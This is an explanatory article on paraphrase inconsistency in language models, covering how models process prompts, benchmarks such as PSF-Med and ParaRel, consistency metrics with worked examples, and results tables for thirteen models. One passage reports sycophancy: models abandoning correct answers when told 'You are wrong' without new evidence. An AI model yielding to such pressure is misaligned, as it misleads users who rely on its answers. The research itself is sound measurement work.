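# Why language models answer reworded questions differently, and whether steering can make them consistent

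## What counts as an inconsistent answer to a reworded question?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and produces a continuation. When people use these models to answer questions, rewording a question sometimes changes the answer. For example, a model might correctly answer "Canberra" to both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", but answer "Sydney" to "Name the capital city of Australia".

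That example is invented, but *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, includes 158 real ones from MedGemma-4B, a Google medical model that reads images and text. In one case, the model answered "Yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) and "No" to "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?" for the same X-ray.

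### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Two wordings of one question therefore give the model different sequences of tokens, which makes different answers possible.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, describe the steps that follow in a standard model. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called an MLP then transforms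 the result at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to what was already there:

x(i+1) = x(i) + [h(i,1) + … + h(i,J)] + m(i)

Here x(i) is the vector entering layer i, h(i,j) is the output of the j-th of that layer's J attention heads, and m(i) is the output of its MLP. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations, or hidden states. Each layer only adds to a running sum, so a researcher can add another vector while the model runs. This technique is called activation steering.

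After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token of the prompt into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case one and the same prompt may get Canberra today and Sydney tomorrow. Or it can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, write the rule as

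a(t) = argmax over v of P(v | x, a(<t))

where x is the prompt, a(<t) is the part of the answer produced so far and v runs over the vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the dice out of the process. If two wordings then get different answers, the difference comes from the wordings (apart from small numerical variation between runs on some hardware).

A language model receives only the text of a question, so a reworded question is a different input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different prompts also produce different final vectors. The distance between the two vectors is such a smooth function of the model's weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the distance isn't zero for all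 weights. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where it is zero, and ordinary training never moves them into it. The proof relies on assumptions about the network that deliberately rounding its numbers can break, but billions of comparisons on six models turned up no two prompts with the same final vector.

Paraphrases can still get the same answer, because many different final vectors give "Canberra" the highest score, much as 20.1 and 20.4 both round to 20. But the network never represents the two wordings identically, so if their answers agree, it is because training made them agree.

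### Paraphrase, consistency, flip and margin

A paraphrase is a rewording of a prompt that asks for the same thing and has the same correct answer. A model is consistent on a question when its answers to all the paraphrases mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues make explicit that the answers don't have to be right. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are consistent, although a program that compares answers letter by letter would count them as different. A flip is a change of answer between two paraphrases of one question, and the flip rate is the share of paraphrase pairs that flip.

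A flip shows that the model's answer changed, but not how far its preference moved. Researchers measure that with the margin, which is the model's log-probability for one answer minus its log-probability for the other. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the margins of "Yes" over "No" for one pair of questions. "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75, which makes "Yes" about 6,300 times as probable as "No". "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, which makes "No" nearly twice as probable as "Yes", so the answer flipped. A fall from 8.75 to 1 would also have been a large effect of wording, but it would not have counted as a flip because the answer would have stayed "Yes".

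### Consistency and correctness

Consistency and correctness vary separately. With ten wordings of the question about Australia, a model can end up in any of these four positions:

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every wording** | "Canberra" ten times | "Sydney" ten times |
| **Answer changes with the wording** | "Canberra" eight times, "Sydney" twice | "Canberra" twice, "Sydney" or "Melbourne" eight times |

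The top right cell is a risk for anyone who tries to make a model more consistent. Flouro and Chadwick asked a very small model for the largest planet in ten wordings, and its answers varied among Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. After they compressed the model, its answers agreed much more often, but six of the ten were that the largest planet is the sun. A model can also be consistent because it ignores part of its input. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B changed its answers to 9.4% of a set of questions when they were reworded, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, 85% of the larger model's answers stayed the same, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of that consistency therefore probably has little to do with what the patient's X-ray shows.

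The case in the bottom left cell is harder to notice, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 144 mathematics problems, each in its original wording and in several paraphrases. The model solved 79.2% of the problems as originally worded. When each problem was scored by the result that most of its wordings gave, the model again solved 79.2%, but seven problems had gone from right to wrong and seven others from wrong to right.

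### Similar effects with other causes

Studies sometimes mix inconsistency across rewordings with several similar kinds of instability, including variation on an identical prompt. When the program samples its tokens at random, the answer can change between runs of the same prompt, so one sample per wording is not enough to tell whether a difference came from the wording or from chance. Faghih and colleagues use deterministic decoding for this reason and treat repeated sampling of one prompt as a separate question.

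Models' answers can also change with layout, such as line breaks, separators, capital letters, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and co-authors in which trivial format changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. These changes affect only how the question is presented, not its wording. The causes may well overlap with those of paraphrase inconsistency, but a model that answers consistently across layouts may still be inconsistent across paraphrases, and vice versa.

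Giving way under pressure, often called sycophancy, is harder to separate from the effect of rewording because some experiments combine the two. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked a question and then replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns, without offering any new evidence. Under "You are wrong", the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions fell by as much as 11.9 points. In a control on 500 questions, they repeated the question nine times without the challenge, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the pressure caused most of the drop. They also tested challenges accompanied by a rewording of the question. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 81.6% to 72.5% when the reworded question followed "Think again", and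 from 80.4% to 50.0% when it followed "You are wrong". Both conditions included the rewording, so the difference between the two falls must come mainly from the challenge, and little can be learned from such results about the effect of a paraphrase by itself.

Finally, a new wording can add information. "My teacher insists it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" adds a claim to the plain question. "Does this patient with a stab wound have a collapsed lung?" adds a fact that should raise the probability of "Yes", so a changed answer may be justified. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model to check its paraphrases and excludes such cases by instructing it that a rewording must not add questions, conditions or information, or alter any entity, time, place, number or relationship.

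### Why strict equivalence is hard to secure

A model can consistently answer "Yes" to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and "No" to "Can you rule out pneumothorax?", because the "No" means it can't rule pneumothorax out. Both questions are about the same finding on the same X-ray, so a careless test might pair them and record the different answers as a flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan drop pairs of this type from *PSF-Med* for that reason.

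The two questions are also not exact opposites. On a blurred X-ray, "No" may be the right answer to both, since the picture shows no evidence and is too poor to exclude anything. Only answering "Yes" to both is a contradiction, and a test that compares words would record it as perfect agreement.

Smaller changes in wording can also change the correct answer. The correct answer to "Might there be pneumothorax?" can be "Yes" when the correct answer to "Is there pneumothorax?" is "No". The same substitution can preserve the answer to one question but not another. Asking for the seat of government instead of the capital makes no difference for Australia, but for the Netherlands it changes the answer from Amsterdam to The Hague.

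Researchers therefore filter their paraphrases, and the filters differ in strictness. In *PSF-Med*, a second language model keeps a pair only if both questions would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. Faghih and colleagues ask a judge model whether the two questions are interchangeable and rest on the same assumptions, then require another model to find that each question entails the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these filters in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

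Some pairs of questions treated as rewordings may differ in meaning. In the sample flips that Sadanandan and Behzadan print, "a collapsed lung" replaces "pneumothorax" in one pair and "lung collapse" replaces "atelectasis" in another. Atelectasis is a different condition, in which the lung tissue itself has lost its air. If the same everyday phrase can refer to two diagnoses, a model may change its answer because the wording is ambiguous. Sadanandan and Behzadan selected these cases partly by the similarity of the two questions' embeddings (numerical summaries of their text), but questions with similar embeddings can have different answers. Any study's flips probably include some doubtful pairs like these, though the pleural effusion example shows that not all flips are doubtful.

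### Why it matters

Two doctors who ask about the same X-ray in their own words can get opposite answers, and if each asks only once, neither has any sign that something is wrong. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, culture and command of the language, so the quality of someone's answers could depend on how close their phrasing is to one the model handles well. They did not test this on different groups of users, and their paraphrases came from a language model.

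Inconsistency also makes benchmark scores less reliable, because a standard benchmark asks each question once, in one wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 58.5% correctly in every wording and 85.7% correctly in at least one. The 76.3% score alone doesn't show which answers would have stayed correct if the questions were reworded.

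## How is consistency across paraphrases measured?

Faghih and colleagues scored a single set of GPT-4.1's answers on TruthfulQA in three ways and got 76.3%, 58.5% and 85.7%. Other studies use different measures, so "more consistent" can mean different things in different papers. Before measuring consistency, someone has to write the paraphrases and check that they have the same meaning.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

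Faghih and colleagues took factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and math questions from GSM8K and MATH-500, all public benchmarks. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword each question several times. To vary the rewordings, they included a hint in each request about either structure (reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms, switch between active and passive) or tone (formal, casual, polite and so on).

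They then removed near-copies. For each paraphrase, they divided the number of words it shared with the original by the length of the shorter text, and kept the paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8. "What is the capital city of Australia?" contains all six words of "What is the capital of Australia?", so it scores 1.0 and is removed. "Which city is Australia's capital?" shares only "is" and "capital", two of its five words, so it scores 0.4 and is kept. Without this step, a test could fill up with trivial edits that would change hardly any model's answers.

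Two models then checked each paraphrase's meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether it was interchangeable with the original, and BART-large-MNLI scored entailment, which had to reach 0.75 in both directions. Both directions were needed to catch added details, because a paraphrase that adds a detail may entail the original, but the original doesn't entail the paraphrase.

Finally, people checked a sample of the paraphrases. They agreed with the filters 92.4% of the time on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA. One concern is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them, helped grade the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Human agreement on GSM8K then rose to about 97.7%.

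Older tests relied more on people. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 factual relations. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" are two patterns for one relation. Experts curated the patterns, and graduate students then judged 156 candidate paraphrases, agreeing with the experts on 95.5%. The students also judged 61 pairs that were not paraphrases, without knowing which were which, and agreed with the experts on 98.3% of those. These controls would expose an annotator who answered "yes" every time. In *Hallucination-R1*, at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs and the majority decided, which also guards against careless annotators. Their judgments broadly matched those of the model judges.

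How strictly to define a paraphrase depends on the task. For *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of commonsense reasoning problems. They required only that a rewording keep the correct answer, contradict nothing in the context and fit the same situation. In one problem, the task is to decide whether "You are too lazy to get out of bed" strengthens or weakens the claim that it's okay to cancel a job interview. They accepted "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" but rejected a version about feeling sick, which is a much better reason to cancel.

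### Turning answers into labels

The model under test answers every wording with deterministic decoding, and Faghih and colleagues convert each answer into a label. For multiple-choice questions, the label is the chosen option. Fill-in-the-blank answers are harder to label, because a model might complete "Homeland originally aired on" with "TV", which makes sense but doesn't name the network. Elazar and colleagues therefore allowed only answers from a fixed list for each relation. When they measured consistency, they also left out relations with several right answers, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another hasn't contradicted itself.

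For free-text answers to factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four models as graders. Each grader labelled the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and the researchers kept a label only if at least three of the four graders agreed on it, including both OpenAI graders. They used the same grading instructions for every wording of a question. For mathematics, they converted equivalent numbers to one form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 matched.

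The choice of labels affects how consistent a model appears. If a model is asked for Australia's capital, the three labels for factual questions class both "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as "incorrect", so a model that alternates between them counts as perfectly consistent, while one that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "I don't know" to another counts as inconsistent. In mathematics, Faghih and colleagues measured consistency first with one label for all wrong answers and then with a separate label for each wrong number. With separate labels, they found variation that the single label had hidden, even in strong models.

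Comparing labels also fails if a rewording reverses the question, as "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" does. *SAC3* (2023), a method for detecting language models' false statements, uses a model to judge whether two question-and-answer pairs are equivalent as wholes. This allows a wider range of rewordings but makes the result depend on another model's judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each, where wording 1 is the original.

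| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Assume also that the model's wrong answers to any one question are all the same. Let N be the number of questions and n the number of wordings of each question. Let r(i,j) be 1 if the model gets wording j of question i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let θ(i) be the share of wordings of question i that it gets right. Then θ is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and C, and 0 for D.

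| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/N) Σ r(i,1) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Average accuracy | (1/N) Σ θ(i) | 2.2/4 = 55% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | share of questions whose most common answer is right | 3/4 = 75% |
| Correct on any wording | share of questions with θ(i) > 0 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Correct on all wordings | share of questions with θ(i) = 1 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions whose answer to wording 1 differs from the most common answer | 1/4 = 25% |
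| Conflicting sets | share of questions with at least two different answers | 2/4 = 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | matching pairs of answers ÷ all pairs, where each question has n(n−1)/2 pairs | 28/40 = 70% |

Elazar and colleagues used pairwise agreement, and the other measures follow Faghih and colleagues. Five wordings make ten pairs. All ten pairs match for A and for D, although D is consistently wrong. For B, the three right answers form three matching pairs and the two wrong answers form one, so four of the ten match. C also has four matching pairs. In total, 28 of the 40 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 70% and the flip rate, the share of pairs that don't match, is 30%.

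Original and average accuracy differ by only five points, yet the model gives inconsistent answers to half of the questions. The mismatch rate counts only C, because B's original answer is the same as its majority answer. Faghih and colleagues also separate the cases where the majority vote corrects a wrong original answer from those where it replaces a right one. Here, the vote corrects one of the two wrong answers and keeps both right ones.

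If the model had instead given five different wrong answers to D, pairwise agreement would fall from 70% to 45%, but every accuracy measure in the table would stay the same.

Some measures describe a set of answers in finer detail. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts how many different options a model picks across six wordings of a four-option question, which distinguishes a model that switches between two options from one that picks all four. Faghih and colleagues' "mode share", the proportion of wordings that get the most common label, also distinguishes a five-to-one split from a three-to-three split, which the count of options can't do. Mode share is 0.6 for B and C, and averages 0.8 over the whole example.

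### How accuracy limits agreement

A more accurate model has less room to be inconsistent. Srikanth and colleagues work this out for tasks with two possible answers, where two results match if both are right or both are wrong. If a model gets a share θ of a problem's wordings right, the probability that two wordings drawn at random match is θ² + (1−θ)². Averaged over problems, this gives

P = 1 − 2 × average of θ(i)(1−θ(i))

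Two models that are both right 80% of the time can have different values of P. If one gets four problems out of five right in every wording and the fifth wrong in every wording, its P is 1. If the other gets every problem right in 80% of its wordings, two random wordings of a problem are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so its P is 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. Real models fall between these extremes. The lowest possible value is 0.905 at 95% accuracy but only 0.5 at 50% accuracy. If a treatment raises both accuracy and agreement, part of the gain in agreement may therefore come only from the gain in accuracy.

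Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variance in correctness comes from wording. The total variance is A(1−A), where A is the average accuracy, and the part due to wording is the average of θ(i)(1−θ(i)). In the worked example these are 0.2475 and 0.12, so wording accounts for 48% of the variance. The rest comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

Their formula gives 76% agreement for the worked example, where counting pairs gave 70%. It gives a higher figure because θ² includes the chance of drawing the same wording twice, and a wording always matches itself. Faghih and colleagues' "IID mismatch" rate, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares, also includes these self-matches. With fifty wordings the difference would be under one point, but with five it is large enough to distort a comparison between studies.

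Agreement can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, for example one and the same city for everybody's birthplace. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Similarly, if a model answered "yes" at random to 90% of all wordings, two of its answers would match 82% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

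κ = (P(observed) − P(chance)) / (1 − P(chance))

P(chance) is the agreement expected if the labels kept their overall frequencies but were unrelated to the questions. The random yes-sayer gets a kappa of 0. The worked example, with "right" and "wrong" as labels, has a chance agreement of 50.5% and a kappa of 0.39. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) note in *Flip-Flop Consistency* that Zhou and co-authors used kappa in 2022 to measure agreement across prompts, but most later papers report raw agreement.

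### How the number of wordings changes the score

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, and makes only one kind of mistake. Its behaviour is the same however long the test is, but several scores are not:

| Wordings per question | Correct on any | Correct on all | Conflicting sets | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
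| 5 | 99.97% | 33% | 67% | 68% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 11% | 89% | 68% |

For n wordings, the "any" figures are 1 − 0.2ⁿ and the "all" figures are 0.8ⁿ. Real answers to paraphrases are not independent, so the gap grows more slowly in practice. Adding a wording never narrows it, though, because the model gets another chance to give at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. Pairwise agreement stays the same as wordings are added because it compares only two at a time.

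This also affects comparisons within a single study. The stricter filters used by Faghih and colleagues reduced the number of paraphrases. The original judge left an average of 8.44 per GSM8K question, compared with 7.30 when GPT-5 also had to approve them and 4.37 when the second judge was GPT-5.4-mini. A narrower gap between "any" and "all" under a stricter filter could therefore come from cleaner paraphrases or just from fewer of them.

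Faghih and colleagues interpret "correct on any wording" as the extent of a model's latent knowledge. They reason that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is free text, since even a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands to choose from. But a model rarely guesses evenly among thousands of cities. If it had narrowed Australia's capital to Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne and picked one at random for each of five wordings, it would have an 87% chance of being right at least once. Narrowing the answer to three cities doesn't seem enough to count as knowing the capital.

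### Standard deviation and XParaCon

Many studies report how much accuracy varies from wording to wording. In the worked example, accuracy is 50% on wording 1, then 75%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

√[((−5)² + 20² + 20² + (−5)² + (−30)²) / 5] = 18.7 points

Opposite changes cancel out in this figure. If a model gets question E right in wording 1 and wrong in wording 2, and does the reverse on question F, its accuracy is 50% on both wordings and the standard deviation is zero, even though both answers changed. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Chatterjee and co-authors objected that such a figure also can't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

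Free paraphrases pose a further difficulty because their numbering is arbitrary. Accuracy on "wording 3" has a clear meaning if a study applies the same five templates to every question, but if a model paraphrases each question separately, the third paraphrase of A has nothing special in common with the third paraphrase of B. In the worked example, renumbering the paraphrases of C so that the model is right on 3, 4 and 5 instead of 2, 3 and 4 lowers the standard deviation from 18.7 to 10 points, without any change in the model's answers.

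Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, avoids the cancellation by taking the standard deviation question by question. RoParQ is a multiple-choice benchmark in which each question has three wordings: the original, one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sees each wording with the options in eight different orders, and its accuracy on a wording is the share of those eight that it gets right. Choi's measure is

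XParaCon = −log₂ [(1/N) Σ SD(i)]

where SD(i) is the standard deviation of the three accuracies for question i. If the model is right on all eight orders for two wordings and on four of the eight for the third, SD(i) is 0.236. Were every question like that, XParaCon would be about 2.1. Each extra point means that the average standard deviation has halved.

A model can score well on this scale even when its answers are wrong. On the mathematics questions, Mistral-7B, a small French open model, was 34.4% accurate and scored 2.728, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B from Meta was 73.8% accurate but scored only 1.924, or about 26 points, so the much less accurate model was rated more consistent. A program that picked one of the five options at random would score roughly 3, higher than either model, because its accuracy would stay around 20% for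 every wording.

The comparison is also unfair to Llama. To build RoParQ, Choi kept only questions where Llama-3.1-8B got only one or two of the three wordings right in all eight orders. Of 18,542 mathematics questions, 7,140 met that condition. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore the only model tested entirely on questions chosen because it had answered them inconsistently. RoParQ scores can show whether a change to a model helps on difficult cases, but not how often models change their answers in general.

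### Comparing free-text answers

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so some studies replace "same label" with a degree of similarity. The average over pairs becomes

consistency = (2 / (n(n−1))) × Σ s(a, a′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers and s(a, a′) measures how similar two answers are. If s is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, this is pairwise agreement again. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) tries versions of s that use models trained to recognise paraphrases or contradictions. It also groups answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all answers fall into one group. An earlier study, *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), compares candidate measures with human judgements of which answers agree, a check that any such measure ought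 to undergo.

Cosine similarity takes less compute. A program turns two answers into vectors u and v and computes u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. But answers can be similar in most respects and still contradict each other. In the simplest scheme, where the vectors just count words, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" share three of their four words and have a similarity of 0.75, while "The capital is Paris" and "Paris" mean the same and score only 0.5. Modern embeddings capture far more than shared words, but even a good one may place the two long sentences close together, because both name a French city as the capital.

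According to Hejabi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues' study of model editing, which changes a model's internal states, reported the standard deviation of accuracy on classification tasks and mean cosine similarity on tasks that require generated text. The standard deviation can fall while individual answers still change from one paraphrase to another, and cosine similarity can rise because the answers have become more alike in style or length.

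### Margins

All the measures so far start from the answer that the model gave. The difference in margin between two wordings, q and q′, starts from the probabilities behind it:

|m(q) − m(q′)|, where m(q) = log P(yes | q) − log P(no | q)

In the pleural effusion example, the difference was 9.375. But a difference of 0.4 can change the answer if the margin drops from 0.2 to −0.2. Margins also show when a model is close to flipping on questions where its answers still agree.

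With more than two options, Hejabi and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood of the most likely alternative from that of the majority answer. They divide each log-likelihood by the answer's length, since a longer answer's probability is a product of more terms and would otherwise tend to be lower. Margins require access to a model's probabilities and are hard to apply to answers that can be phrased in many ways.

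Srikanth and colleagues chose to measure correctness instead of confidence, because a low probability for the right answer may come from either the wording or the difficulty of the problem. That is a fair objection to margins from a single wording. It applies less to the difference in margin between two paraphrases, because both pose the same problem.

### Does consistency predict correctness?

Users usually don't know the right answer to the questions they ask a model, so a warning sign of errors that needs no answer key would be useful. Comparing the model's answers to paraphrases of the same question may provide one. If the question has only one right answer, differing answers mean that at least one is wrong, and matching answers are both wrong only if the model makes the same mistake twice.

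Elazar and colleagues saw this in BERT-large, a Google model from 2018. Pairwise agreement was 65.2% on facts that the model got right with at least one pattern and 48.1% on facts that it never got right. This gap appeared even though the first group includes every fact that the model got right with some patterns and wrong with others, which lowers that group's agreement. *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) combined consistency across paraphrases of factual questions with other signals to estimate whether a model's answer was right. The estimates clearly beat the baselines on five models of the time, but this result doesn't isolate the contribution of paraphrases.

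Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested paraphrase consistency by itself, next to three alternatives. One was agreement among repeated samples from an identical prompt, and another was the model's own statement of its confidence. The third was their own method, cross-contextual consistency or C3, which leaves the question as it is and puts a neutral sentence in front of it. A sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, follows a remark that many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend. Wu and colleagues collect 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and define

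C3 = 1 − D(answers without additions, answers with additions)

where D is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. These are averages over 16 models:

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Paraphrases | Repeated samples | C3 |
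|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.490 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Paraphrase consistency predicts correctness well on four of the six benchmarks and barely at all on school statistics. On all six, it predicts better than the models' stated confidence but slightly worse than repeated sampling, which requires no rewording. Wu and colleagues suspect that models used as paraphrasers sometimes change the meaning of a question. A model could then answer correctly and still look inconsistent. If they are right, consistency across strictly filtered paraphrases should predict correctness better.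 C3 performed best in every row, but it is the study's own method and measures sensitivity to added context rather than consistency across paraphrases.

Wu and colleagues found a cluster of school statistics questions that models consistently get wrong, like question D in the worked example. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, which likely explains the weak result on that subject. For the same reason, it is unwise to treat a consistency score as a probability of being right. On SimpleQA, the average gap between paraphrase consistency and accuracy was 41 percentage points, even though the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well.

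Ranking whole models by consistency is even less reliable. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* tested models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters and found that accuracy and size don't by themselves determine how consistently a model answers equivalent questions. For some models, consistency also varied significantly between languages.

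## How often do models change their answers, and how much of that comes from the test?

Researchers noticed the problem before chatbots became popular. According to Faghih and colleagues, Gan and Ng paraphrased the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in 2019, and the accuracy of question-answering systems fell substantially. When Elazar and colleagues ran ParaRel on BERT-large in 2021, the model gave different answers for about a third of the pattern pairs, even on facts that it got right with at least one pattern. Sclar and co-authors reported swings of up to 76 points from changes in formatting, not wording, but these added to the impression that small changes to a prompt could have large effects.

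Since then, models have become far more accurate, and some researchers now argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how the tests score answers.

### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues provide the most detailed recent count. They randomly sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA (obscure facts), 511 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (competition problems). They tested four OpenAI models, two Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba, all with greedy decoding.

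For most combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy across the paraphrases was within five points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was a 7.3-point drop, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500.

Individual answers changed much more. The table gives the mismatch rate, which is how often the original answer differs from the most common one. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

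| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.8% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
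| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

The smallest model had the highest rate, 23.3%. An average can hide these changes, most clearly for Qwen-3 1.7B. On TruthfulQA, it was right on 16.9% of questions both in their original wording and by majority vote, yet the two labels differed on 23.1% of questions.

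The share of questions whose wordings received at least two different labels is higher still. The highest headline figure is 47.6%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, and GPT-4.1 ranges from 7.7% on MATH-500 to 29.7% on SimpleQA. These figures are probably too low. Faghih and colleagues also report the share separately for questions that a model first got right and questions that it first got wrong. Combining the two groups for GSM8K gives 64.9% for Qwen-3 0.6B, compared with the headline 47.6%, and 26.5% for GPT-4.1, compared with 15.1%.

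The higher figures fit the other results better. GPT-4.1 got 96.5% of the GSM8K questions right in at least one wording and 70.0% right in every wording, a difference of exactly 26.5 points. The 87.2% that the same paper gives elsewhere for the share right in every wording can't be correct, because it would leave only 9.3% of questions with mixed results. Two wordings drawn at random could then disagree at most 4.7% of the time, but the reported rate is 8%.

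Models also answer multiple-choice questions inconsistently. For RoParQ, Choi kept the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently, which were 16% of the questions from ARC (school science), 18% from MMLU (academic subjects), 30% from CommonsenseQA and 39% from MathQA. Some of these reflect the order of the options more than the wording, because each wording was tested with the options in eight orders and failed if the model got even one wrong.

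### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Two models look stable on SimpleQA, with mismatch rates of 1.8% and 2.6%, because they hardly ever attempted an answer. Qwen-2.5 7B declined 97.1% of the questions in their original wording, and Llama-3.1 8B declined 95.9%.

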